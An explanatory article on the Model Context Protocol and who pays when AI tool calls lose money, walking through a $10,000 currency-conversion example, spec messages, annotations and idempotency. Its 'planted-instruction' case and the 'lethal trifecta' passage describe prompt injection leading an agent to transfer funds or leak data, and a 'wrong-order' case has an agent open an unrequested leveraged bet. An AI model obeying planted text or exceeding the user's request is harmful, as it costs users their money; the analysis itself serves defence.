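# The Model Context Protocol and liability for losses caused by AI tool calls

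## Tool calls, the parties behind them, and the question of who pays

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open interface standard for connecting AI applications to outside software and data. It specifies the messages that two programs exchange, so that independently built programs can work together. An assistant that supports MCP can search a company's files, edit a database or place an order with a broker, using tools that were not designed for that particular assistant. Some of these actions can lose money or destroy data when they go wrong. Engineers alone cannot determine which of the companies behind an action must compensate for these tool-mediated losses, or whether the user will actually receive the money.

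### How a text model comes to act

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot move money or delete a file on its own. It acts only because the program around it treats some of its output as instructions. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. The model may answer in prose or write a tool call, which is a structured request that names one of the tools and fills in its inputs. The program then runs the matching code and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

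OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides this loop into five steps. The model produces the call and the final answer. The program does the other three steps, including running the tool, which is the only step that changes anything in the world. Anthropic's *How tool use works* likewise says that the model "never runs anything on its own".

A currency conversion tool might have three inputs, an amount, a currency to sell and a currency to buy, which the model fills in as "10,000", "US dollars" and "Canadian dollars". The tool's code then sends the order to a broker through the broker's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a company's software accepts from other programs. Olvera (2025), in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, describes APIs as digital doorways. An order that arrives through the API can look the same whether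 a person tapped a button in an app or a model wrote a tool call.

Developers can make tool calls follow a set format. In OpenAI's strict mode, for example, every call must fit the tool's declared inputs, so an amount is always a number. But the number can still be wrong: an order for $100,000 fits the format even if the user meant $10,000.

### From custom connectors to a common standard

The program also needs a way to reach the broker. Each service has its own API, with its own names, login procedure and error codes, so for a long time developers wrote a separate connector for each pair of application and service. Connecting ten assistants to a hundred services this way takes a thousand connectors. If every assistant and service supports one common standard, it takes 110 pieces of software, one for each. Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of MCP's Python code, told Olvera that before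 MCP, developers had to build all the tools from scratch for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks and does not just answer questions. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says the company released the protocol because every new data source needed its own custom implementation.

The saving also matters for losses, because a common standard lets a user connect a tool to an assistant even if the two companies behind them have never dealt with each other. Writing a custom connector usually required someone at one company to deal with the other, or at least to accept its developer terms.

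MCP began at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that David Soria Parra pitched the idea to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and that Anthropic published the protocol on 25 November of that year. Olvera reports that its designers first wanted to connect Claude's desktop application to local files and simple tools, and that checks on whose account a tool may access came later.

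By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had also adopted the protocol, as the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) noted when it took over MCP that December. The foundation is a fund under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software, and was co-founded by Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, Anthropic promised that the project's maintainers would continue to run it as before. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organisations by October 2026, with Royal Bank of Canada among the newcomers. Overseeing the standard does not make the foundation a party to the calls people make with it.

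MCP's software development kits, the ready-made code from which developers build MCP programs, were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. The figure for November 2025 was more than 90 million. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so these figures reflect developers' activity, not the number of users. Tool calls are more relevant here because each one could cause a loss. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were at 98 times their January level, but doesn't give the number of calls. At the time, OpenAI was extending ChatGPT's MCP support to tools that take actions.

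### Five parties to one conversion

In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, a report for *Fortune* magazine, Lichtenberg (2026) imagines a consumer asking an AI assistant to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent loses the money on a bet nobody asked for, and Lichtenberg asks who pays it back.

Five parties stand behind the request:

- The user owns the money and makes the request.
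- The host company runs the assistant.
- The model developer trained the language model inside it.
- The server operator offers the currency tool.
- The broker holds the user's account and carries out orders.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), defines terms for programs but not for companies. The host is the AI application the user uses directly, and it controls which tool calls go ahead. The client is the part of the host that exchanges MCP messages with a server. The server is the program that offers the tools, here by passing orders to the broker's API.

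In practice one company often fills several of these roles. Anthropic develops Claude, runs the Claude applications and, for a few tools such as web search, runs the tool's code too. A broker could operate its own server. The example keeps all five roles separate because wherever two companies are involved, one can blame the other. Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company Simbian, described a version of this problem to Olvera. Once thousands of employees' assistants reach dozens of systems through MCP, he said, an employer struggles to trace any action back to its source.

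The user has $25,000 with the broker and has given the server permission to place orders and make transfers. The broker charges 1% on each conversion. If all goes well, the user ends the day with Canadian dollars worth $9,900, after paying a $100 fee.

### Four ways to lose the money

In the wrong-order case, the model sends an order the user did not ask for, opening a leveraged currency position (a bet made largely with borrowed money) when the user wanted a plain conversion. At fifty-to-one leverage, $10,000 supports a position of $500,000, so a 2% move in the wrong direction wipes out the user's entire $10,000. The server and the broker have both carried out the call exactly as the model sent it.

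In the false-description case, by contrast, the model picks the right tool and fills in the right inputs, but the server's tool does not work as described. It converts $9,200 and moves the other $800 to an account the operator controls. The user loses $800 and may not notice for some time, since a conversion did take place.

In the planted-instruction case, text written by an outsider leads the model to make a harmful call. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The model opens a web page to check the day's exchange rate. The outsider has hidden an instruction there for AI assistants to send the funds to a certain account for "settlement", and the model calls the transfer tool. The outsider withdraws the money and disappears, and the user loses $10,000.

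In the repeated-order case, a missing reply causes a loss without a bad decision or a theft. The broker carries out the conversion, but the reply never arrives, so the client tries again and the broker converts a second $10,000. The user is left with unwanted Canadian dollars worth $9,900. Changing them back costs another 1% and leaves $9,801, a loss of $199 if the exchange rate hasn't moved.

Few people would hire a lawyer over $199 or even $800, so a legal right that looks adequate for the wrong-order case may be of little use in the smaller ones. Blame also seems to lie with different parties: the model developer or the host company in the first case, and the server operator in the second. In the planted-instruction case, whoever planted the instruction is out of reach. After a repeated order, the companies can argue over whose software should have caught the duplicate.

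In all four cases, the user has to hand over the money before anyone can check the result. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example of the same conversion, in which a user provides $10 to change into Canadian dollars and agrees to a $2 service fee. If the user had ordered a set of slides instead, the fee would be most of what was at stake, and refunding it would more or less settle the matter. But if the conversion fails, refunding the fee still leaves the user $10 short. The paper calls the $10 the principal, but lawyers also use that word for a person on whose behalf someone else acts, so "delegated funds" is the safer term.

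### Liability, loss allocation and compensation

"Who pays?" runs together three questions with different answers.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone else for a loss. If a court finds that the server operator in the false-description case owes the user $800, the operator is liable for that amount. But if the operator was a one-person company that has since closed with no money left, the user can't collect on the judgment.

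Loss allocation rules, which may come from law, a contract or a payment scheme, determine which party finally bears a loss. The host company might refund the user's $800 under a contract that obliges the server operator to repay the host. The user's involvement ends with the refund, but the operator bears the loss.

Compensation is money or restoration that reaches the person who suffered the loss. In the planted-instruction example, the host company might credit the user with $10,000 to keep a customer and avoid bad publicity, while denying that it owed anything. The user would then be fully compensated even though the thief, who owed the money, had paid nothing.

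Hua and colleagues include a table of how other trades deal with risk, with a column for who bears whatever risk remains, but the entries do not always identify who finally bears the loss. For construction, the column lists the insurer or surety (a surety is a firm that guarantees the contractor's work). A surety pays the client when the contractor fails, but it can normally claim the money back from the contractor, so the party that compensates the client is not always the one that bears the loss. For online marketplaces, the column lists the platform's escrow account, which only holds money. Whether the buyer or the seller loses depends on the rule for releasing it.

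### The claim that standards leave liability open

In their survey of earlier research, Hua and colleagues claim that work on tool use, including MCP-style interfaces, does not by itself specify "how economic liability is allocated when execution is incorrect or incomplete". To address this, they propose a payment standard that adds escrow and underwriting to an agent's task.

The sentence is plausible, but the paper gives little support for it. The paper covers several lines of research, including agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and for MCP-style designs it cites another research paper rather than the specification. It also dates from April 2026, three months before the current version of the protocol. Two of the seven authors work at t54.ai, the company that publishes the code for the proposed remedy, so they have an interest in there being a gap to fill. The claim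 may still be true, but somebody has to check it against the specification.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap. It argues that protocols increasingly settle how agents exchange messages but not how their actions remain accountable once someone has delegated a task to them. Accountability here means signed records that tie an action to an agent. Such records could help a user prove a case, but they would not oblige anyone to pay. *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026), written from inside the foundation, defends a narrow protocol that specifies the contract between client and server and leaves surrounding concerns to systems that already handle them. Jones was discussing logging and access to models and does not mention liability, but the same reasoning would keep liability out of the protocol.

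In its narrow form, the claim is that the standards contain no rule on who bears a loss, and reading the specification is enough to test that. Lichtenberg goes much further. His answer to the question of who pays the user back is "Right now, nobody has to." Whether he is right depends on contracts, statutes and card network rules, which can oblige someone to pay even if the protocol does not. Hua and colleagues make a more limited claim than Lichtenberg, writing that in most current deployments the user pays the fee and "bears the residual execution risk". They cite no source for this description of current practice.

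## What the Model Context Protocol specifies

The current version of the MCP specification is dated 2026-07-28. The next is due on 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap updated on 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Most of the specification sets out what each message between a client and a server must contain, which program may send it and how the other must respond. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. A program can depart from a recommendation for good reason and still conform to the standard, but it can't ignore a requirement.

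### Messages, and what a server can offer

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, an older, general-purpose format that one program uses to ask another to run a named operation. JSON represents data as text, with a label in front of each value. A request names the operation, or method, and carries an ID. The response repeats the ID and contains either a result or an error. Notifications have no ID and get no reply, so they suit updates such as a change in the list of tools.

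Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a client may reuse a request's ID only after receiving the reply to that request. The rule's only function is to let the client match replies to requests, and nothing requires the server to pass the ID on to the broker.

A server can run on the user's computer or remotely. A remote server, like the one in the currency example, receives each message as a separate HTTP request, the kind a browser sends to a website.

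Servers offer tools, resources and prompts. Resources are data that the host can read, such as a file or an account statement, and prompts are templates for requests. Orders go through tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* describes these as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically, based on the text it is given. In the planted-instruction case, that text includes the outsider's web page.

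### Finding the tool

To learn what a server offers, the client sends a request with the method `tools/list`. The currency server might return three tools: `convert_currency`, `open_position` for leveraged trades, and `transfer_funds`. The definition of the first could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "description": "Sells one currency held at the broker and buys another. Fee: 1%.",
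  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
      "sell": { "type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "CAD", "EUR"] },
      "buy": { "type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "CAD", "EUR"] }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "sell", "buy"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
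      "sold": { "type": "number" },
      "fee": { "type": "number" },
      "bought": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "sold", "fee", "bought"]
  }
}
```

Besides the name and description, a tool definition contains an input schema, which specifies the values a call must contain and their form. In this example, they are a number above zero and two currency codes from a fixed list. An optional output schema does the same for the result. Both use JSON Schema, a separate standard for describing the structure of data. A definition may also include annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves.

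The server operator chooses all the wording of a tool's description. The client receives the description but not the code behind it, so the listing would look the same if the description were false.

A tool's name only has to be unique within its own server. If two servers both offer `convert_currency`, the client should tell them apart, for instance by putting a label for the server in front of each name. A server's list of tools can change over time, or differ between users who have granted different permissions. Since July, each list comes with a lifetime, during which the client may reuse its stored copy. If the server sets a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, the model may be choosing from a list that is up to five minutes old.

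### The call and the reply

Once the model has picked `convert_currency` and filled in the three inputs, the client wraps them in a `tools/call` request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: convert_currency
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
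  "params": {
    "name": "convert_currency",
    "arguments": { "amount": 10000, "sell": "USD", "buy": "CAD" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleAssistant",
        "version": "3.1"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Only the tool's name and the contents of `arguments` come from the model. The host company's software supplies everything else, including the ID, the version and the lines at the top. A real request would also carry a credential showing that the user has granted access.

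The server must check the inputs. It then turns them into an order for the broker's API, in whatever form the broker prescribes. That order is outside MCP, so neither the client nor the model sees it unless the server operator chooses to report it. The broker sets the exchange rate, takes its fee and confirms the trade to the server. At an assumed rate of 1.40 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, the $9,900 left after the fee buys 13,860 Canadian dollars, and the server replies:

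```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "structuredContent": {
      "order_id": "FX-3081",
      "sold": 10000,
      "fee": 100,
      "bought": 13860
    },
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "{\"order_id\":\"FX-3081\",\"sold\":10000,\"fee\":100,\"bought\":13860}"
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The figures come from the broker, but the server operator's software writes the reply. In the false-description case, it could return these same numbers after converting only $9,200. The numbers would fit the output schema, so the client would have no basis for rejecting them. Someone would have to check the account itself to discover the missing $800.

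The reply to a tool call can contain the result in two fields. `structuredContent` holds data that other programs can process, and it must match the tool's output schema if there is one. `content` holds unstructured text, images, audio or links for the model. The specification recommends repeating the structured data there as text for older clients. In a post about the protocol's August 2026 roadmap, the maintainers acknowledge that a server's developer can't know which field a given client will show the model. If the two don't match, the model may tell the user something different from what is in the host company's records. The maintainers plan to redesign this part of the protocol.

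Finally, the model reads the server's result and writes a message to the user. MCP has no rules for that message, so the model can summarize a correct result incorrectly.

### What a schema check catches

A schema check compares the inputs with the definition. The following calls would all reach the server as well-formed requests:

| What the model writes | Does it fit the tool's schema? | Outcome |
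| --- | --- | --- |
| A conversion with no amount | No | The server reports the missing value |
| A conversion of "ten thousand", in words | No | The server reports that it needs a number |
| A conversion of 100,000, when the user asked for 10,000 | Yes | The broker refuses, because the account holds $25,000 |
| A conversion of 20,000, when the user asked for 10,000 | Yes | The broker converts $20,000 |
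| `open_position` with a stake of 10,000 at fifty-to-one leverage | Yes | The broker opens the position |

In the last row, the wrong-order case, the model chooses a different tool and fills in its inputs correctly. The broker's balance check stops the $100,000 order only because the account is too small.

The server operator could tighten the schemas, for example by capping the amount or limiting leverage to two-to-one. That would reduce the largest possible loss for everyone, including customers who do want leverage. Tighter schemas still wouldn't give the server any information about what this user wants, because the operator writes them once, before any user makes a request.

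### Two kinds of error

A protocol error means that something is wrong with the request as a message, or that the server itself has failed. If the model asks for a tool called `convert_money`, which doesn't exist, the response contains an `error` with a numeric code in place of a result. A tool execution error means that the request was in order but the tool couldn't do what it asked. Bad input values belong here, as do failures of the broker's API and refusals under the broker's own rules. The server reports them inside an ordinary result:

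```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Refused: 100000 USD exceeds balance of 25000 USD." }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The word "complete" refers to the exchange of messages. The order itself has failed, as `isError` indicates.

Tool execution errors are kept separate from protocol errors because a model can often fix them. Clients should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again, but they don't have to pass on protocol errors. This is sensible when the model has got a date wrong, but it can backfire when money is at stake. A model that reads the refusal above might try again with $25,000, the user's entire balance.

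An error of either kind does not prove that no money moved. If the broker carries out the conversion but its confirmation never reaches the server, the server may report an API failure based on the information it has, with `isError` set to true, even though the order went through.

### What changed in July 2026

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release candidate for the July version and called it the largest revision since the protocol's launch. In earlier versions, a client and a server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and identify the features each supported. The server could also issue a session ID, which the client included in later requests. The July version removes the handshake and the session ID. MCP is now stateless, meaning each request contains everything the server needs to process it. An operator running twenty copies of a server can therefore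 let any copy handle any request without a shared store of sessions.

As a result, the client has to state the protocol version and its own capabilities in every request, and the server must reject a request that leaves either out. A client can ask for a server's versions and features in advance with a new method, `server/discover`. Clients and servers should also give their names, but the protocol doesn't verify them, so any program could call itself "ExampleAssistant".

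**Requests for more input.** A server that needs something from the user during a call now answers the call with a result of type `input_required`. Previously, it sent the client a separate request. Suppose the operator wants confirmation of every conversion above $5,000. The server returns the question and a string called `requestState`, which contains whatever the server needs to continue. The client asks the user the question, then resends the original call under a new ID with the answer and the string.

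In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says this can be used to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it and to confirm a query that would delete data. But a server may ask questions only if the client has declared support for them. The request shown earlier declares no capabilities, so the server would have to either carry out the order without confirmation or refuse it.

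**Handles.** Some jobs take several calls. The currency server might have a `get_quote` tool that returns a rate and an identifier, or handle, such as `q_58c1`, which the model includes when it places the order. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed handles as the replacement for sessions. The protocol treats a handle as ordinary text, so the model has to copy the right one into the next call. The server should check each time that the caller is entitled to use it.

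**Routing headers.** The method and the tool's name now also appear in the HTTP headers, the lines above the body of the request. A company that sends its traffic through a gateway can use these headers to block every call to a tool such as `transfer_funds` without reading the request bodies. The server must reject a request whose headers and body don't match, since otherwise a caller could name a permitted tool in the headers and run a blocked one from the body.

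Operators can also have inputs copied into headers, but only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. The `amount` in the example may have decimals, so it can't be copied. A gateway could enforce a spending limit from the headers alone only if the server took amounts in whole cents.

The protocol now formally allows optional extensions outside its core, and clients and servers declare which ones they support. Official extensions include Tasks, for long-running work, and MCP Apps, for screens that a server supplies. Other organisations can define extensions under their own prefix, so they could attach payment or refund terms to tool calls without changing the core protocol.

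### Does the protocol prevent a repeated order?

In the repeated-order case, the connection breaks after the broker has carried out the conversion sent under ID 7 but before the reply arrives. Under the previous version, a client could reconnect and receive the messages it had missed, if the server supported this. The July revision removed this feature. According to the protocol's changelog, a broken stream "loses the in-flight request", and clients "MUST re-issue it as a new request" with a new ID.

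So the client sends the same order again under ID 8. The server has to process each request independently, and nothing in the message marks the order as a repeat. A user who wanted two conversions would produce the same two orders. The broker converts another $10,000, leaving $5,000 in the account, so a third attempt would fail.

Taken literally, the changelog requires a client to repeat an order that may already have gone through. The wording was more likely meant to specify how a client should repeat a call if it does so, but a host company whose assistant had placed the same order twice could cite the literal wording.

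The cancellation rule makes it harder to establish what happened. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server that is streaming its response to treat a closed stream as a cancellation. The server should stop work as soon as practical and must not send further messages about the request. But stopping work doesn't reverse a completed trade, and the server can no longer respond to request ID 7 to report that the money has already moved.

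The protocol does help clients decide whether to repeat a failed call. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but selling $10,000 is not. A server can label a tool with `idempotentHint`, which a client may take to mean that the tool is safe to call again after a failure, according to a post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Without the label, the client should assume that repeating the call is unsafe, so a cautious client wouldn't automatically resend the conversion. But clients vary in how strictly they follow such defaults, according to the same post.

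The Tasks extension gives the client an identifier for checking a job's status, so it doesn't have to send the job again. This doesn't help if the connection breaks before the identifier arrives. For calls that need more input, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends that `requestState` expire quickly and work only for one user and one request. The same string could still work twice before it expires, so an operator who needs it to work only once must program the server to enforce that.

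Payment companies have a more direct remedy, the idempotency key. King Yew C describes it in a consultation response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The sender attaches a unique key to each payment instruction, and the receiving system stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored result instead of paying again. If both conversion requests had carried the same key, the request with ID 8 would have returned the result that never arrived for ID 7, and the user would have kept the $199.

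MCP has no standard field for idempotency keys. In March 2026, following discussions in a working group on financial services, a developer submitted a draft of one for the Python development kit in *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026). A maintainer closed it the same day, explaining that the kit can't include fields that the specification lacks. The maintainer added that the project had earlier deferred idempotency keys to a future proposal, which nobody had filed yet. Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, which runs to October 2026, includes no such proposal, although there may be an open draft. The November roadmap doesn't list idempotency keys among its planned deliverables either.

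In May, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warned that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" and that developers may overlook it. *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* (Akuma, 2026) notes that the July revision still does not "make side effects safe to retry". AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises operators to make their tools idempotent because clients now re-issue broken calls.

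An operator can follow that advice today by adding a key to the tool's inputs, or by accepting each quote identifier only once. A key among the inputs works well if the client resends the call unchanged. If the model writes a new call after reading about a timeout, it may make up a new key, and the order goes through again. A standard field would let the client's code manage the key instead of the model. The server would also have to pass a key to the broker, because a reply can also get lost between the server and the broker.

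### How other interface standards compare

Function calling covers the step before MCP, between the host's program and the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats for it are similar, but OpenAI puts the input schema under `parameters` and Anthropic puts it under `input_schema`. MCP specifies how the program reaches a tool that another company runs, which neither format covers.

OpenAPI, which predates today's AI assistants, is a format for describing ordinary web APIs. The broker in the example could publish an OpenAPI document that lists every operation its API supports, with the inputs, possible responses and login methods. Developers can generate much of a connector's code from such a document.

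The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets one agent hand a whole task to another. The receiving agent's operator publishes an "agent card" listing the agent's skills. The user's assistant could ask a broker's agent to convert the money, then follow the task as its status changed from "working" to "completed" or "failed". The broker's agent would choose the tools and fill in the inputs, so a wrong order might originate on the broker's side.

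| Standard | Where the description comes from | What the caller sends | How it learns of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calling | The host's developer | A function name and inputs, written by the model | The host's program returns the error to the model |
| MCP | The server operator | A tool name and inputs | A protocol error or a tool execution error |
| OpenAPI | The API's operator | An HTTP request in the documented form | An HTTP status code, often with details |
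| Agent2Agent | The other agent's operator | A message describing the task | An error or the status of the task |

All four rely on a machine-readable description, an agreed format for requests and a way to return results and errors. An OpenAPI document can also link to the API's terms of service, which may well cover liability. MCP's tool definition has no field for such a link, so the currency server's list gives a host the tool's inputs and outputs but not the operator's terms for using it.

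## What the protocol says about safety and leaves unsaid about liability

A technical standard could deal with a lost $10,000 in three ways, and MCP uses none of them. It could define a message field in which the server operator states what it will refund. It could assign the loss by rule, for example by making the host company bear the cost of a repeated order. Or it could bind somebody to pay, as a card network binds the banks that join it. MCP does contain a fair amount about safety, and some of that could matter in a dispute over the money.

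### Looking for a liability rule

A tool definition has no field for a refund policy, a limit on liability or a link to the operator's terms. Requests and results can carry extra information in an object called `_meta`, and the protocol reserves keys there for matters such as the protocol version, progress updates and tracing a request across systems. Besides the general error codes from JSON-RPC, the specification adds three of its own, for mismatched headers, a missing client capability and an unsupported version.

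Operators can add their own keys to `_meta` under a prefix they control. The currency server's operator could attach this to `convert_currency`:

```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/refund-terms": "https://example.com/refunds"
}
```

Every client that requested the list of tools would receive the link, so MCP can carry a promise to pay. But it has no standard format for one, and off-the-shelf clients don't read keys they don't recognize, according to a March 2026 Model Context Protocol post on annotations. The user would therefore probably never see the link.

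The specification has many rules about what each program must do, but none covers who bears the loss if a program fails to comply. For example, a server must reject a malformed request, and a client must give each new request its own ID. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes in the July revision, and none concerns losses.

The specification also doesn't oblige anyone to pay for losses. Its requirements apply to clients and servers, which are programs, and the companies that build them don't have to sign anything or join a scheme. The currency server's operator can start offering tools without telling the protocol's maintainers.

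The official extensions deal with long-running work, user interfaces, instructions for models and access control. Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* listed 32 final and four accepted proposals in May 2026, and none of their titles mentioned liability, refunds or compensation. The index excludes drafts, so somebody may have a draft about these subjects open. It would probably wait a long time for review, because maintainers give their time first to the five priority areas in the protocol's August roadmap, which don't include liability.

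Outside the project, TombStone Dash's *MCP Billing Spec v1* (2026) proposes a common format for MCP tool billing, receipts and dispute resolution. It is one company's draft, and it could help the user only if both the host company and the server operator adopted it.

So the narrow claim from Hua and colleagues, that interface standards do not allocate economic liability, holds for MCP.

### Consent that the protocol cannot enforce

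The specification's front page comes close to a rule that would protect the user. In the June 2026 draft of the current version, Model Context Protocol lists principles for security and trust, including that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" and that users must understand the operations they consent to. Read literally, these principles cover every order in the currency example.

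The same page then says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". For example, when the currency server receives a call to `convert_currency`, nothing in the request shows whether a person approved it. Even if the protocol added a field for approval, a carelessly written host could fill it in without asking anybody.

Words such as MUST and SHOULD have their special meaning only in capitals, and the consent principles are in lower case, so a host that never asks the user anything can still conform to the standard. The Model Context Protocol's tools page does use capitals when it recommends that there SHOULD always be a human who can refuse a tool call. It adds that the protocol doesn't prescribe any particular way for users to interact with tools.

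### What servers must do and clients should do

The protocol places its firmest safety duties on servers. They MUST check all tool inputs, implement "proper access controls", limit how often callers can use a tool, and remove or disarm harmful content in what they send back.

These duties would do little in the currency example. In the wrong-order case, the inputs are valid, and the access controls let the order through because the user gave the server permission to trade. A rate limit might stop a thousand orders a minute, but it won't catch two orders a few seconds apart. The duty to sanitize outputs applies to the planted-instruction case only if another MCP server fetched the web page with the hidden text, not if the host's own browsing tool did. Even where the duty applies, the tools page doesn't define sanitized output, and a filter could easily miss an instruction to send money because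 it is ordinary text.

The protocol's safety provisions for clients are mostly recommendations. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user the inputs before making a call, check results before passing them to the model, set time limits on calls and log tool use. A time limit ends the client's wait for a reply, but it doesn't cancel an order that the broker has already received.

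A confirmation prompt would be the most useful of these, but how much it helps depends on the case:

| Case | What the prompt shows | Could the user stop the loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong order | `open_position`, $10,000, fifty-to-one leverage | Yes, if the user reads it and knows what leverage is |
| False description | `convert_currency`, $10,000 into Canadian dollars | No, because the prompt matches the request |
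| Planted instruction | `transfer_funds`, $10,000 to an unfamiliar account | Yes, unless the word "settlement" sounds convincing |
| Repeated order | `convert_currency`, $10,000, for the second time | Perhaps, but the user may assume the first order failed |

According to the March post, developers who build agents that work on their own regard confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to restrict what the agent can access. A prompt can also count against the user later, since the companies can point out that the user approved the call.

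### The four annotations

Annotations are meant to help a client decide when to ask. They arrived in the March 2025 version of the protocol, and four of them describe a tool's behaviour with a simple true or false:

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | How a client might use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
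| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add to them | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed setting | True | Check its output for untrusted content if true |

A client should assume that a tool without annotations changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. `convert_currency` fits that description, so an honest operator could leave out its annotations. "Destructive" is the safer label because the tool sells the user's dollars, although Model Context Protocol's C# SDK documentation defines the term only as the opposite of purely additive changes. No annotation indicates that a tool can spend money or how much, so a tool that deletes a shopping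 list and one that opens a $500,000 currency position can carry identical labels.

The defaults are cautious, so every change from them gives the client a reason to apply fewer safeguards. An operator who wants to avoid a confirmation prompt only has to label a tool as read-only. The protocol doesn't check the label against the code, so a tool marked read-only can still delete files or move money.

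For this reason, clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The maintainers settled on calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, in the TypeScript kit's documentation, is closer to Hosmer's view, advising clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

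Each client also has to decide which servers to trust. According to the March post, most treat every server the user has installed as trusted. The user in the currency example connected the server, so many clients would accept any annotations it supplied.

### Would distrust have saved the $800?

Suppose the operator in the false-description case has also labelled the tool as read-only to avoid a confirmation prompt. A client that doesn't trust the server will ignore the label and ask the user to confirm. The user will see what looks like an ordinary $10,000 conversion and approve it, and the $800 will still be lost.

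Someone could build a tool that steals $800 without giving it a false annotation. All four default values would be accurate, because the tool changes things, is destructive, would do more damage if called again, and reaches the outside world.

The false statement is in the description, but the capitalised requirement covers only annotations. The front page extends the warning to any description of a tool's behaviour, though with a lower-case "should". Clients can't ignore descriptions in any case, because the model uses them to choose a tool.

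A label promising compensation wouldn't work either, for a reason found in the maintainers' test for new annotations. They ask whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract, and by "contract" they mean something software enforces, not a legal agreement. They argue that an annotation that is useful only when true belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it, such as access control. A "refunds guaranteed" label is useful only when true, and it would be least reliable on the servers where users were most likely to need a refund.

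Annotations might help more in the planted-instruction case, where the danger comes from a combination of tools. The March post refers to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An attacker who controls any of that content can get the agent to send the private data out. Researchers demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

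A similar defence could work in the currency example, although it involves money instead of data. Once the model has read an outside web page, the client could treat the whole conversation as contaminated and require the user's approval for every later call to `transfer_funds`. The model would be just as easy to fool, but the user could stop a transfer before the money left.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* gave an interest group four draft proposals to consider in April 2026. One, written by employees of GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity, and another would let a client run checks before a tool call. The group can only recommend changes. None of the four proposals' titles concerns what happens after a loss.

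### Does MCP have security requirements?

Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, claims that the specification "does not define normative security requirements", that is, security requirements that a program must follow in order to conform.

The claim is wrong. The four capitalised duties on servers are normative, and they concern security. They appear in the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which was in force when Syed wrote, and in the first version, published a year earlier. The current text has several more. For example, clients MUST reject icon addresses that could run code, and MUST NOT reuse login credentials issued by one authorisation server with another.

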